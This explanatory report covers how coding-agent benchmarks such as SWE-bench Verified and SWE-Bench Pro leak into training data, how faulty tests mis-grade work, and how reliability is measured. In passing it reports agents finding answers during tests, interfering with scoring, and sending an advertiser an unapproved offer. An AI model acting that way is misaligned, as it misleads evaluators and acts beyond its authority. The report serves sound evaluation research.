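# Agent evaluations: keeping tasks out of training data and measuring reliability

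## What an agent evaluation measures, and how its score can mislead

An agent evaluation tests an AI model that uses tools over many steps, and grades what it did or produced. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce more text. It can only write on its own, so other software turns some of its text into actions, such as opening a file, running a command or sending an email. A model working this way is called an agent. Developers test agents on collections of tasks, called benchmarks, and publish the share of tasks solved. Companies choose models partly on that figure, and researchers use it to decide whether a new method works.

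### One task from start to finish

In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Robert Grosse reported a small fault in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Two of Django's username checks were meant to accept only letters, digits and a few symbols, but they also accepted names ending in a line break. Their pattern ended in `$`, which in Python matches just before a final line break as well as at the very end of a text. Grosse suggested replacing the pattern's start and end markers, `^` and `$`, with the stricter `\A` and `\Z`.

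That Django bug report is now one of the 2,294 tasks in *SWE-bench*, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from code changes that fixed a reported issue in one of 12 Python projects and came with tests. It also belongs to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people checked by hand. The SWE-bench website publishes each task as a record containing the issue text, the starting version of the code, the tests, and the gold patch, which is the original human-written code change used as the reference solution.

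The agent gets the issue text and a copy of Django from before the repair, but not the tests. The model works on the code through a harness, the software that gives the model tools, passes on the results and sets limits on time or cost. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and harness together, so the same model can score differently in a different harness.

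One attempt by an agent at one task is a run, and the full record of its steps is a trace. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) prints extracts and summaries from two agents' runs at the Django task. System A first looked for `validators.py` in the folder `contrib/auth`, but the harness reported that there was no such folder. It searched again, found the file and changed the two patterns. It then wrote two test scripts, which crashed because they lacked Django's settings. A third script tested the patterns on their own and showed that both now rejected a name with a trailing line break, and the agent submitted its work. The trace of this two-line repair is almost 99,000 characters long. System B made the same edit, but it compared the old and new patterns directly and ran Django's 494 authentication tests before it finished.

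The verifier decides whether a run succeeded. It can be a set of tests, a script or a judge model. SWE-bench's verifier applies the agent's patch and the developers' tests to the old code, then runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the original repair and must now pass. The pass-to-pass tests passed before the repair and must still pass; Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 of these per task. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a single failure in either group fails the whole run, with no credit for a partial fix. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and the aggregate score is the mean over all tasks.

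These tests examine behaviour, which matters because a verifier that compared the agents' text with the gold patch would have marked two sound repairs as wrong. The fix that Django's developers merged changed only `$` to `\Z` and kept `^`, because `^` and `\A` do the same thing in this setting. Both agents wrote `\A` instead of `^`.

A question-and-answer test is simpler. It compares one response to a fixed question with a reference, and nothing the model writes changes the next question. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* that interactive evaluation differs because what an agent meets next depends partly on what it did before. System A's wrong guess about a folder, for example, changed what it saw, and it had to recover. A scripted conversation would not count as interactive, however long it was, if its later prompts were fixed in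 advance. Grading also differs. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the verifier has to check the database for a reservation because the agent's statement doesn't show that one exists.

Johnson and Helm estimate that a single run uses hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and that a full evaluation often costs more than $2,000, which helps explain why so many published scores rest on one run per task. Most verifiers check only the end of the trace. Xuan and colleagues mapped existing interactive benchmarks and found that they mostly measure final success and measure little about whether an agent recovers from mistakes. On the Django task, such a verifier cannot credit System B for running the 494 tests.

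### Contamination and its forms

Contamination is a model's exposure to evaluation tasks or their solutions during training. It is hard to avoid because developers train models on text from the internet, and benchmark builders often take their tasks from there too. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a study that used a search engine for web-scale text, found that contamination happened in several ways. Some benchmarks, including SWE-bench, had drawn on existing web pages. Other items had later appeared in online quizzes, or in papers and blogs that quoted them as examples.

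The simplest case is exact contamination, which *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines as the presence of the same item in both the training data and the test data. A developer can look for these verbatim copies by searching for runs of words that the two datasets share.

That search misses paraphrases. In Chen and colleagues' example, the training data contain a request for a Python function that checks whether a number is prime, and the test adds a sentence about being a helpful code assistant before the same request. They count this as contamination but note that others disagree, because recall and reasoning are hard to tell apart once the wording has changed. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a fairly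 small model (13 billion parameters) to the level of GPT-4.

A solution can also leak into training data without its task. Every release of Django since the repair contains the corrected patterns, so a model may have been trained on the answer many times without being trained on Grosse's report. SWE-bench's own record includes the gold patch with the note "don't look at this if you're trying to solve the problem", but a web crawler can still collect it. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) warns that even after a developer deletes exact copies of the questions, solution fragments and discussions may remain and still point to the answer. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Verified and found that the benchmark had reached models' training data.

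Training on the same kind of task is harder to classify. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts it as contamination when the training examples come from roughly the same distribution as the test, as two random halves of one benchmark would. Jimenez and colleagues, by contrast, gathered 19,000 training tasks of the SWE-bench type from 37 other projects and considered the risk of contamination removed because no project appeared in both the training and test sets. Training tasks are now made in bulk. *Terminal-World* (2026), for example, describes a way to generate command-line tasks for training agents, each from a description of a skill and an invented user.

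Angulo and colleagues count prior exposure as contamination when it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the claimed ability. That seems right, and it means that whether exposure counts as contamination depends on the claim. Practice on thousands of Python bugs is a fair way to become good at fixing Python bugs, but a poor basis for saying that an agent copes with unfamiliar software work. They propose changing names, numbers or other details that should make no difference, and reporting the score on the altered tasks beside the original one. A drop larger than chance would explain would suggest that the model had learned the template.

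This report uses three terms when describing how to keep tasks out of training data. A training cutoff is the date after which no material entered a model's training data, and outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's statement of that date. A canary string is a unique marker that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. It works only if developers cooperate. A held-out task is one that its authors keep private so that it cannot enter training data.

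Keeping tasks secret prevents only some kinds of exposure. Angulo and colleagues ask whether secrecy would have prevented the exposure. It would have for a copied or reworded test item, but not for a private medical test written from published case reports, since the reports themselves are in the training data. Secrecy would not have prevented exposure of the Django task either, because the repair would still have been public if SWE-bench had been secret from the start.

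### Answers found during the run, and faulty grading

Search-time contamination occurs when an agent uses its tools to find evaluation answers during the test. This can happen even if the model's training data was clean. The agent might find a web page with the benchmark's answers, or look through a project's version history and find the later change that fixed the bug. Angulo and colleagues conclude that whoever runs the evaluation has to control the agent's access and read the traces. Someone with access to both the benchmark and the training data could check once for exposure in training. But whether an agent finds answers during the test can vary with the run, the model and the harness, so the benchmark's developers cannot vouch for anyone else's score.

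Even if no task has leaked, a score can mislead because the verifier grades an attempt incorrectly. OpenAI's instructions to the people who reviewed SWE-bench tasks described the most common problem, which is tests that depend on a function name, variable name or error message that the gold patch introduced and the issue text never mentioned. An agent can fix the bug and still fail because it couldn't guess the name or message. Anthropic reports a similar defect in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where some tasks asked for a script without giving a file path, but the tests looked for it in one particular place. Anthropic also reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

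Verifiers can also accept work they should reject. Xuan and colleagues point out that a patch can pass every test and still be brittle, and an agent may also interfere with the scoring itself. Angulo and colleagues distinguish such interference from search-time contamination by asking whether the agent changed what it knew about the answer or what the scorer did with an answer already given. These problems need different remedies, because blocking web access doesn't fix a bad test, and even a perfect test will pass an answer copied from the web.

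### How much a leak can add

Suppose that a share *c* of a benchmark's tasks is contaminated, that the agent solves those tasks at a rate *q*, and that it solves the rest at a rate *p*. Its score is then

score = (1 − *c*)*p* + *cq*

Suppose an agent solves half of the tasks it has not seen (*p* = 0.5), 30% of the benchmark's tasks are contaminated (*c* = 0.3), and the agent solves 90% of those (*q* = 0.9). Of every 100 tasks, it solves 35 of the 70 clean ones and 27 of the 30 contaminated ones, so it scores 0.62. If the contaminated tasks are otherwise no easier than the others, contamination raises the score by *c*(*q* − *p*) = 0.12. A better agent, with clean training data and a true rate of 0.58, would rank below this one.

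The excess is larger for weaker agents. With the same *c* and *q*, an agent whose true rate is 0.3 scores 0.48, an excess of 0.18, so the gap between the two agents shrinks from a true 0.20 to a measured 0.14. Contamination that affected every model equally would therefore still distort a comparison.

A reader also can't work out the true rate *p* from the published score alone. A score of 0.62 fits the case above, but it also fits an agent with no contamination and a true rate of 0.62, or one with *c* = 0.6, *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.7. Anyone who knew which tasks had leaked could drop them and measure *p* on the rest, but when a model's developer keeps the training data private, no one outside the company has that list.

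The same calculation covers search-time contamination if *c* is the share of tasks whose answers the agent found during the test. Faulty grading needs a different correction. A verifier that wrongly rejects one in ten correct solutions lowers a true success rate of 0.5 to a measured 0.45. With the same verifier, the contaminated agent's score falls from 0.62 to about 0.56, which is closer to the true rate only because the two errors partly cancel.

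### What a mean hides

Even on a clean benchmark with a perfect verifier, one run per task doesn't show how consistently an agent solves each task. An agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the others would score about the same as one with a 70% chance of solving each task on any run.

Running each task three times shows the difference between the two agents. The steady agent succeeds at least once on 70% of tasks, and every time on the same 70%. The erratic agent succeeds at least once on about 97% of tasks, but every time on only 34%. (The chance that all *k* runs at a task succeed is called pass^k.) Which agent is better depends on the work. If someone can easily check the results and discard the failures, the erratic agent will complete nearly every task within three tries. If mistakes take effect immediately, the steady agent is better, provided its user has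 learned which tasks it fails.

Real agents fall in between. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks, each a working day in a simulated organization, and ran each task three times. The best agent, built on the model Astra 6.2, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run, 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have solved only about 32% every time, so it is clearly more reliable on some tasks than on others. In one task, the agent plays a television programming director. It passed one of the three runs, but in the other two it emailed an advertiser an offer of airtime before the sales manager had agreed, a mistake that another attempt would not undo.

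*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measures this contrast as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences in task difficulty, with the rest coming from the agent's inconsistency on the same task. This share is 1 for the steady agent and 0 for the erratic one. In the paper's illustration, two agents both score 73%, but one has a share of 0.66 and the other 0.30.

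Inconsistency also makes an agent's average score vary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of twelve set-ups, for a total of 60,000 runs. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten passes through the benchmark was used. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero did not eliminate this variation, because small numerical differences in the computation remain and can change the course of a run. A reported gain of two or three points, measured with one run per task, may be due entirely to chance.

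More runs would give a more precise average score, but they would not show whether an agent's failures are predictable or how much damage they do. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a harmless formatting error and a deleted file lower accuracy equally. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

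## SWE-bench Verified: how a leading benchmark was found to be in training data

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to stop too. It had helped to create the benchmark eighteen months earlier, and announcements of leading models had since come to include a score on it as standard. OpenAI said that many of the tasks models still failed had tests that rejected correct work, and that every leading model it examined could reproduce parts of some tasks or solutions from memory. A large audit with published numbers supports the claim about faulty tests, but the evidence of memorization is mostly a handful of examples, which leave open how much exposure to the tasks had raised the scores.

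### Choosing the 500 tasks

SWE-bench draws on 12 Python projects hosted on GitHub. For each resolved issue, Jimenez and colleagues took both the gold patch and the tests from the pull request (the proposed code change) that resolved it. This saved a lot of work, but the people who wrote those tests were checking their own solution and had no reason to allow for a different one.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required the repaired code to issue a warning with the exact wording the developers had chosen in a discussion the agent never sees.

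To weed out such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers who knew Python review a random 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. Three people separately scored each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue text was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions, and OpenAI removed the task if any of them gave it a 2 or a 3. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. From the roughly 540 left, it kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and filled the remaining places at random. Even so, the reviewers estimated that 196 of the final 500 tasks would take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

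GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one, which OpenAI took as a sign that the old tests had understated what agents could do. The filter did not address contamination, and OpenAI warned in the same announcement that models trained on internet text had probably been exposed to the tasks.

### Tests that rejected correct work

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The audit found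 that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had serious faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person.

In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. One of these tasks concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted its diagram generator to read type hints, which are notes that specify what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the gold patch introduced and the issue text never mentions. If an agent's solution uses any other name, the import fails and the tests in that file don't run.

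In another 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One task comes from a pull request for SymPy, an algebra package, that fixed three problems in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task describes only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other faults.

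All 82 tasks had passed the 2024 review, although any one of three reviewers could have removed them. The 59.4% covers only tasks that o3 found hard, so it is weak evidence about the other 362. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so an agent that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The top score of 80.9% was 2.7 points below that. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the same agent's score varied by about that much between runs of the benchmark.

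The ceiling is a soft one, though, because a model can sometimes pass a flawed task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. Suppose that these were among the 82 and that the top-scoring model solved just as many. It would then have solved about 373 of the 418 sound tasks, with some 45 still to go, so the benchmark had more room left in it than the ceiling suggests. By April 2026 the ceiling had given way altogether. Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained*, a company blog post, gives Anthropic's figure for that model as 87.6%. If Anthropic ran all 500 tasks, Opus 4.7 must have passed at least 20 of the flawed ones. (Not everyone does run all 500. The research group Epoch AI was still using the benchmark in 2026, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives its number of tasks as 484.)

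### Passing an impossible test

The tests for one Django task, django-14725, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue text doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, in its written reasoning on the task, said there was such a parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and that the hidden tests would check new behaviour. Django did add `edit_only` in version 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model knew of it from Django's release notes.

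An agent without that leaked knowledge could write a good fix and still fail the faulty test, and being a better programmer would not help it much. On a sound task, a capable agent can work out the answer whether or not it was in the training data. Exposure therefore raises scores more on a benchmark with many underspecified tests than on a clean one. As scores approach the ceiling, exposure also becomes one of the few ways left to gain points.

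Still, this example doesn't show that GPT-5.2 had trained on the task itself. Django's release notes are ordinary documentation, and a model could learn about `edit_only` from them without training on any SWE-bench file.

### Questioning three models about the tasks

To look for more direct evidence, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests so that it could recognise correct details in the other models' answers.

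GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details of the task. It could change the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the question, and the prefill (opening words placed in the model's answer). It could also adapt its approach to what had worked so far. After each turn, a judge model labelled how much new task-specific information had appeared and rated the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 knew the answers and could give them away, another judge checked every "strong" case for hints that revealed too much. OpenAI's staff then read the strong examples they published, one for each model.

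GPT-5.2 received the ID of a Django task and a fragment of its description containing the words "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It named the right file and method and wrote the two lines that the gold patch adds, which end the login attempt if either the username or the password is missing. The fragment had not mentioned the password. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines before a step that looks for the username under another name, such as an email field, while the gold patch puts them after it. GPT-5.2's version would reject any login whose username arrived under the other name. The model did describe its diff as approximate.

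Claude Opus 4.5 received the ID of a task from Astropy, an astronomy package, and a short summary of the issue, which was about stopping an automatic data conversion. It named the file and the method and quoted, word for word, a comment and the four lines of code beneath it. The gold patch deletes exactly those lines, so they were in Astropy's code before the fix, and any agent attempting the task can read them there. Opus could have learned them from any older copy of Astropy, and remembering them would save an agent little more than some searching.

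Gemini 3 Flash was given only django-11099, the ID of the username task that Robert Grosse reported, and it produced a version of the issue text and a patch with the right file, line numbers and pattern. This is the most convincing of the three examples. Grosse had suggested changing both markers in the pattern, and the two agents that worked from his report did so. Gemini's patch changes only `$`, as the merged fix did. Even its issue text recommends `^` with `\Z`, which Grosse had not proposed, so the model seems to have learned the fix better than the report.

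OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks reached "strong" for each model. It left out models that reason at length before they answer. It also acknowledged that the three models it chose probably differ in capability, so the examples can't show which company's model had the most exposure. OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-Bench Pro, the newer benchmark it recommended instead, and found fewer and milder cases, with no model reproducing a complete gold patch. This gives some reassurance that GPT-5 could not prompt a model into producing a solution it had never trained on.

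*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a slower experiment that measures how often models recall tasks. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and watched for details they had not yet shown it. Every model tested gave clear signs of recall on more than 65% of tasks and produced parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes tasks where a model only named the right file or function, which it could have learned from the project's code.

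### Other ways to detect exposure

Anyone with access to a model's training data can search it for the benchmark's text, but outsiders can't do this for closed models. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites a search for duplicates that found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the training data of StarCoder, an open code model. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the repaired code instead and found 78.9% of the benchmark's patches in The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models. The two searches may not have covered exactly the same data, but most of the gap is expected, because a search for copies of a task's record misses fixes that survive in the project's later code.

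Membership inference is meant to detect whether a text was in a model's training data without access to that data. It uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the text, on the theory that they are higher for text it was trained on. Wu and colleagues tested four such methods on three open models whose training data they could check. They measured success by AUC, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing, and the methods scored about 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified. Bug fixes are often too small for the methods to detect. In one Astropy task, the gold patch replaces a `1` with `right`, and the methods gave the two versions nearly identical scores. Many providers of closed models also don't disclose the probabilities these methods need.

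Wu and colleagues propose BenchChecker, a method that needs only the text a model produces. It gives the model the beginnings of code snippets from a project and counts how often the model supplies a rare word that it couldn't infer from the context. If that happens more often than expected by chance, the project was probably in the training data. The method then checks whether the fix was still in the project's public code at the model's training cutoff. On the three open models, it reached an AUC of about 0.94 for SWE-bench Verified. It misses fixes that developers had removed or heavily rewritten by the cutoff. It also can't show whether the model remembers a particular fix, because the second step doesn't query the model.

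Completion tests check whether a model has memorized benchmark material. If a model can produce a benchmark's canary string, it has almost certainly trained on a file that contained the string, since nobody could guess it. A model that can't produce the string may still have trained on the tasks, because people copy tasks without the string and models don't reproduce everything they train on. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) applied the same idea to solutions, giving eight models the code just before each repaired passage in SWE-bench Verified and asking them to continue it. The share of tasks in which a model reproduced at least one passage exactly ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. Some of those matches may be good guesses, since a one-line repair can be the obvious next line. The study did not run this test on other benchmarks to see how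 often that happens.

A related check compares an agent's successful patches with the gold patches. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer set of coding tasks, includes this check and reports low similarity, which is evidence against word-for-word copying. The agent could still have remembered the idea behind a fix and written it differently. High similarity is also ambiguous when the issue text nearly dictates the fix.

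Comparing old tasks with new ones gets around the need for training data. An early attempt found nothing. Jimenez and colleagues wrote in the original SWE-bench paper, in a line that *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) quotes, that "difficulty does not correlate with issue resolution date". Later models gave a different result. Liang and colleagues asked ten of them to name the file that needed repair from the issue text and the project's name alone. They also reported results without the issues that contained a file path or an import statement. On what remained, o3 was right for

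- 70% of SWE-bench Verified tasks
- 63% of older SWE-bench tasks outside the Verified subset
- 50% of newer tasks from the same 12 projects
- 47% of tasks from seven other popular Python projects.

Familiarity with the projects can't explain the drop from the older to the newer tasks, because both come from the same projects. The clearer descriptions in the Verified set can't explain it either, since the 63% comes from tasks outside that set. However, newer issues may involve files that didn't exist when o3's training ended. Some of the newer tasks may also have been in its training data, because Liang and colleagues required them to be newer than the benchmark but not newer than every model. *The Recall Trap* (2026), which studies how agents search code, instead uses a project's popularity as a rough measure of exposure. But every project in the benchmark is popular, and the paper acknowledges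 that a benchmark newer than the training cutoff would be the decisive control.

Comparisons with other benchmarks depend on how similar the tasks are. Prathifkumar and colleagues found that two Claude models could name every file that needed editing in 63% to 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, from the issue text alone, but in only 12% of tasks from another benchmark, BeetleBox. When naming one correct file was enough, the models succeeded on 71% to 73% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 43% to 45% of BeetleBox tasks. The gap is still large, but much of the original difference probably arose because BeetleBox fixes involve more files.

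The ideal control would be a set of private tasks that differed from the public ones only in exposure. Liang and colleagues came close with an internal set of 75 tasks, on which o3 found the right file only 18% of the time after the same filtering. But those tasks also come from GitHub projects, and they are in C#, a different programming language, so the low score could reflect the language as easily as the lack of exposure.

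### How much exposure raised the scores

A model that can recite a patch has been exposed to it, but it may not have needed that memory to solve the task. OpenAI says it found evidence that models that have seen the problems are more likely to succeed. The evidence it published is the `edit_only` reasoning and the 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 passed. Those tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so passing them all through memory alone would have added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score. Some passes could have been lucky guesses, and memory could also have helped with ordinary tasks. OpenAI did not compare a model's success on tasks it could recite with its success on similar tasks it couldn't, or report a score on matched tasks the model had never seen. Without either comparison, its statement that gains on the benchmark "increasingly reflect" exposure is reasonable but unproven.

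In a small study, *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) retested all three of OpenAI's published examples. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt nine SWE-bench Verified tasks five times each in separate sessions, on the theory that remembered answers will be identical and reasoned ones will vary. On the two Django tasks, the model gave five identical patches, almost at once and with no visible reasoning. On the Astropy task, it reasoned through the problem each time, its solutions varied, and its patches were not much like the gold patch. The previous version, Opus 4.5, had quoted code for that task word for word. Song counts the Astropy case as a false alarm, which is consistent with the quoted lines already being in the old code. The Django results are not clear evidence of memorization either, because Grosse's report spells out the fix and five identical answers could come from reading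 it carefully.

Wu and colleagues estimated the effect by removing the tasks that BenchChecker flagged and recalculating the scores of the ten best agents on the public leaderboard as of October 2025. All ten scores fell, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The leading agent solved 394 of all 500 tasks (78.8%), 130 of the 174 unflagged tasks (74.7%), and 81% of the flagged ones. In the earlier formula, *c* is then about 0.65, *q* is 0.81 and *p* is 0.75, so contamination adds about 4 points. The effect looked larger on tasks that should take a person one to four hours, where the same agent's rate dropped from 45% to 36%, but only 25 such tasks were left after the removal.

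This estimate assumes that the unflagged tasks are as easy as the rest, but they may be harder. They are mostly tasks where developers later removed or rewrote the repaired code, and code that needs rewriting may have been difficult to begin with. Wu and colleagues also found that the relative drop shrank from 42.5% for models released in 2023 to 5.2% for those released in 2025. They interpret this as better generalization, but it would also follow from the formula, since a leak adds less to a stronger agent's score.

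Chen, Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by disguising the projects while keeping the same tasks. Their software rewords the issue, renames the project's files, classes and functions, reorders definitions, and rewrites some of the code near the bug without changing what it does. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The agent works with the new names, and the software translates its commands back to the original ones, so the original tests still show whether it has succeeded.

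| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Rewording the issue made almost no difference on its own. Renaming caused most of the drop, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points in the three models for which Chen, Yang and colleagues tested it separately. The agents also took many more steps, mostly to find their way around the code. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

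Odd names might make any project harder to work on, whether or not the model saw it in training. To check, the researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that were newer than the model, and it scored 17.27% with and without the disguise. This is the right kind of control, but it covers only one model and 19 solved tasks. If the agent had lost the same proportion of its successes as on SWE-bench Verified, the difference would have been only four or five tasks. The experiment also measures more than the effect of a leaked benchmark. Renaming everything in Django will slow down an agent that knows the project, as it would a programmer who has worked on it for years. The lower score is probably the better guide for a company whose code is private, but it can't be used to work out how many points came from training on the 500 tasks and their solutions.

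Developers could narrow this down by searching their own training data for the tasks. Anthropic has reported a partial check. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a personal blog post, quotes a footnote from the Opus 4.7 announcement in which Anthropic says that its screens flagged some SWE-bench problems for signs of memorization and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 holds without them. But a lead can hold even if both scores are inflated. The post criticizes Anthropic for not saying which problems it flagged, and without that list nobody else can recalculate either score.

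## SWE-Bench Pro: held-out and private tasks

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, had released that benchmark five months earlier. Its tasks work like SWE-bench's, but about 60% are private, and Scale took the public ones from code that it expected AI companies to keep out of their training data. These precautions did not improve the quality of the tests. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. Outsiders can't tell whether the private tasks are better.

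### Three sets of tasks

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), who introduced the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and divided them into three sets.

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects, and anyone can download it.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects. Scale keeps it private so that it can check later whether models have become overfitted to the public set.
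- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that Scale bought from startups. Scale publishes models' scores on it, but for legal reasons can't release the code.

The open-source projects all use the GNU General Public License (GPL) or a similar "copyleft" licence. Anyone may use and change such code, but whoever distributes a program built on it must offer the source code on the same terms, which Django's licence does not require. A company that sells a closed model therefore has a reason to avoid training on copyleft code, in case a court decides that those terms extend to the model or its output.

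The held-out tasks resemble the public ones, so a model that had trained on the public tasks should do noticeably worse on the held-out set. Comparing scores on the two sets can't show whether a model had trained on the projects' code, because the code of all 23 open-source projects is on the web. The commercial set is a better test of that, although a lower score there could also mean that the startups' code is harder to work on.

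Deng and colleagues also tried to avoid the unfair tests found in SWE-bench. They took each task from two consecutive versions of a project, one before a change and one after. People then rewrote the developers' notes as a clear problem statement, listed the requirements that the tests check, and gave the names of any functions the tests call. In one task, the agent must make Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue, look up missing details in Google Books. The requirements include writing a function called `stage_from_google_books`, a name the agent could hardly have guessed. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%.

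The tasks are also larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. Gold patches change an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, and every patch changes at least 10 lines. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines.

### Public scores against private ones

Every model with scores on both the public and commercial sets scored lower on the commercial set. The early scores below come from Deng and colleagues. The later public scores come from Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*. The later commercial scores come from Morph, which sells access to coding models and copied the scores from Scale's private leaderboard.

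| Model | Scores as of | Public set | Commercial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | September 2025 | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | September 2025 | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | September 2025 | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | September 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | September 2026 | 59.1% | 43.4% |
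| Muse Spark | September 2026 | 55.0% | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | September 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% |

The gap between public and commercial scores can look much larger if the scores come from runs with different limits. Deng and colleagues give two public scores for Sonnet 4: 17.6% when each run could take at most 50 turns and cost at most $2, and 42.7% in another set of runs. According to Scale Labs, runs without those limits could take up to 250 turns at any cost. Morph puts the 42.7% next to the commercial score of 9.1%, which appears to come from the limited runs. That makes the fall 33.6 points, while the like-for-like fall, from 17.6%, is 8.5 points.

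The early gaps can't be due to training on the benchmark, because all five of those models came out before Scale published it. The models may have trained on the public projects' code, or the startups' code may have been harder. Training on the public tasks would have widened the gap for later models, but it isn't clearly wider. The early models lost between 22% and 48% of their public score on the commercial set, and the later ones between 9% and 27%. This is only weak evidence against a leak, since Scale changed the harness in the meantime and a proportional loss tends to shrink as scores rise.

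The commercial set is also small. The later scores on it have margins of error of about 6 points, so Opus 4.6's 4.8-point drop could be chance. GPT-5.4's 15.7-point drop is too large to be chance, and the model fell from second place to last among the four later models in the table.

The held-out set would give a better answer, since it differs from the public set mainly in being private. Scale has had it since 2025, but Scale Labs says results on it won't appear on the public leaderboards. Some high-scoring models also lack commercial scores. For Claude Opus 5.5, Morph lists a score of 89.9% on the public set, measured by Anthropic, but no score on the commercial set.

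### The second audit

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit of the public set. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates it to July 2026, five months after the recommendation. OpenAI noted that the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but not all of that gain came from better models. The 23.3% matches GPT-5's score at medium effort under the 50-turn and $2 limits. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% with those limits and 41.8% without them.

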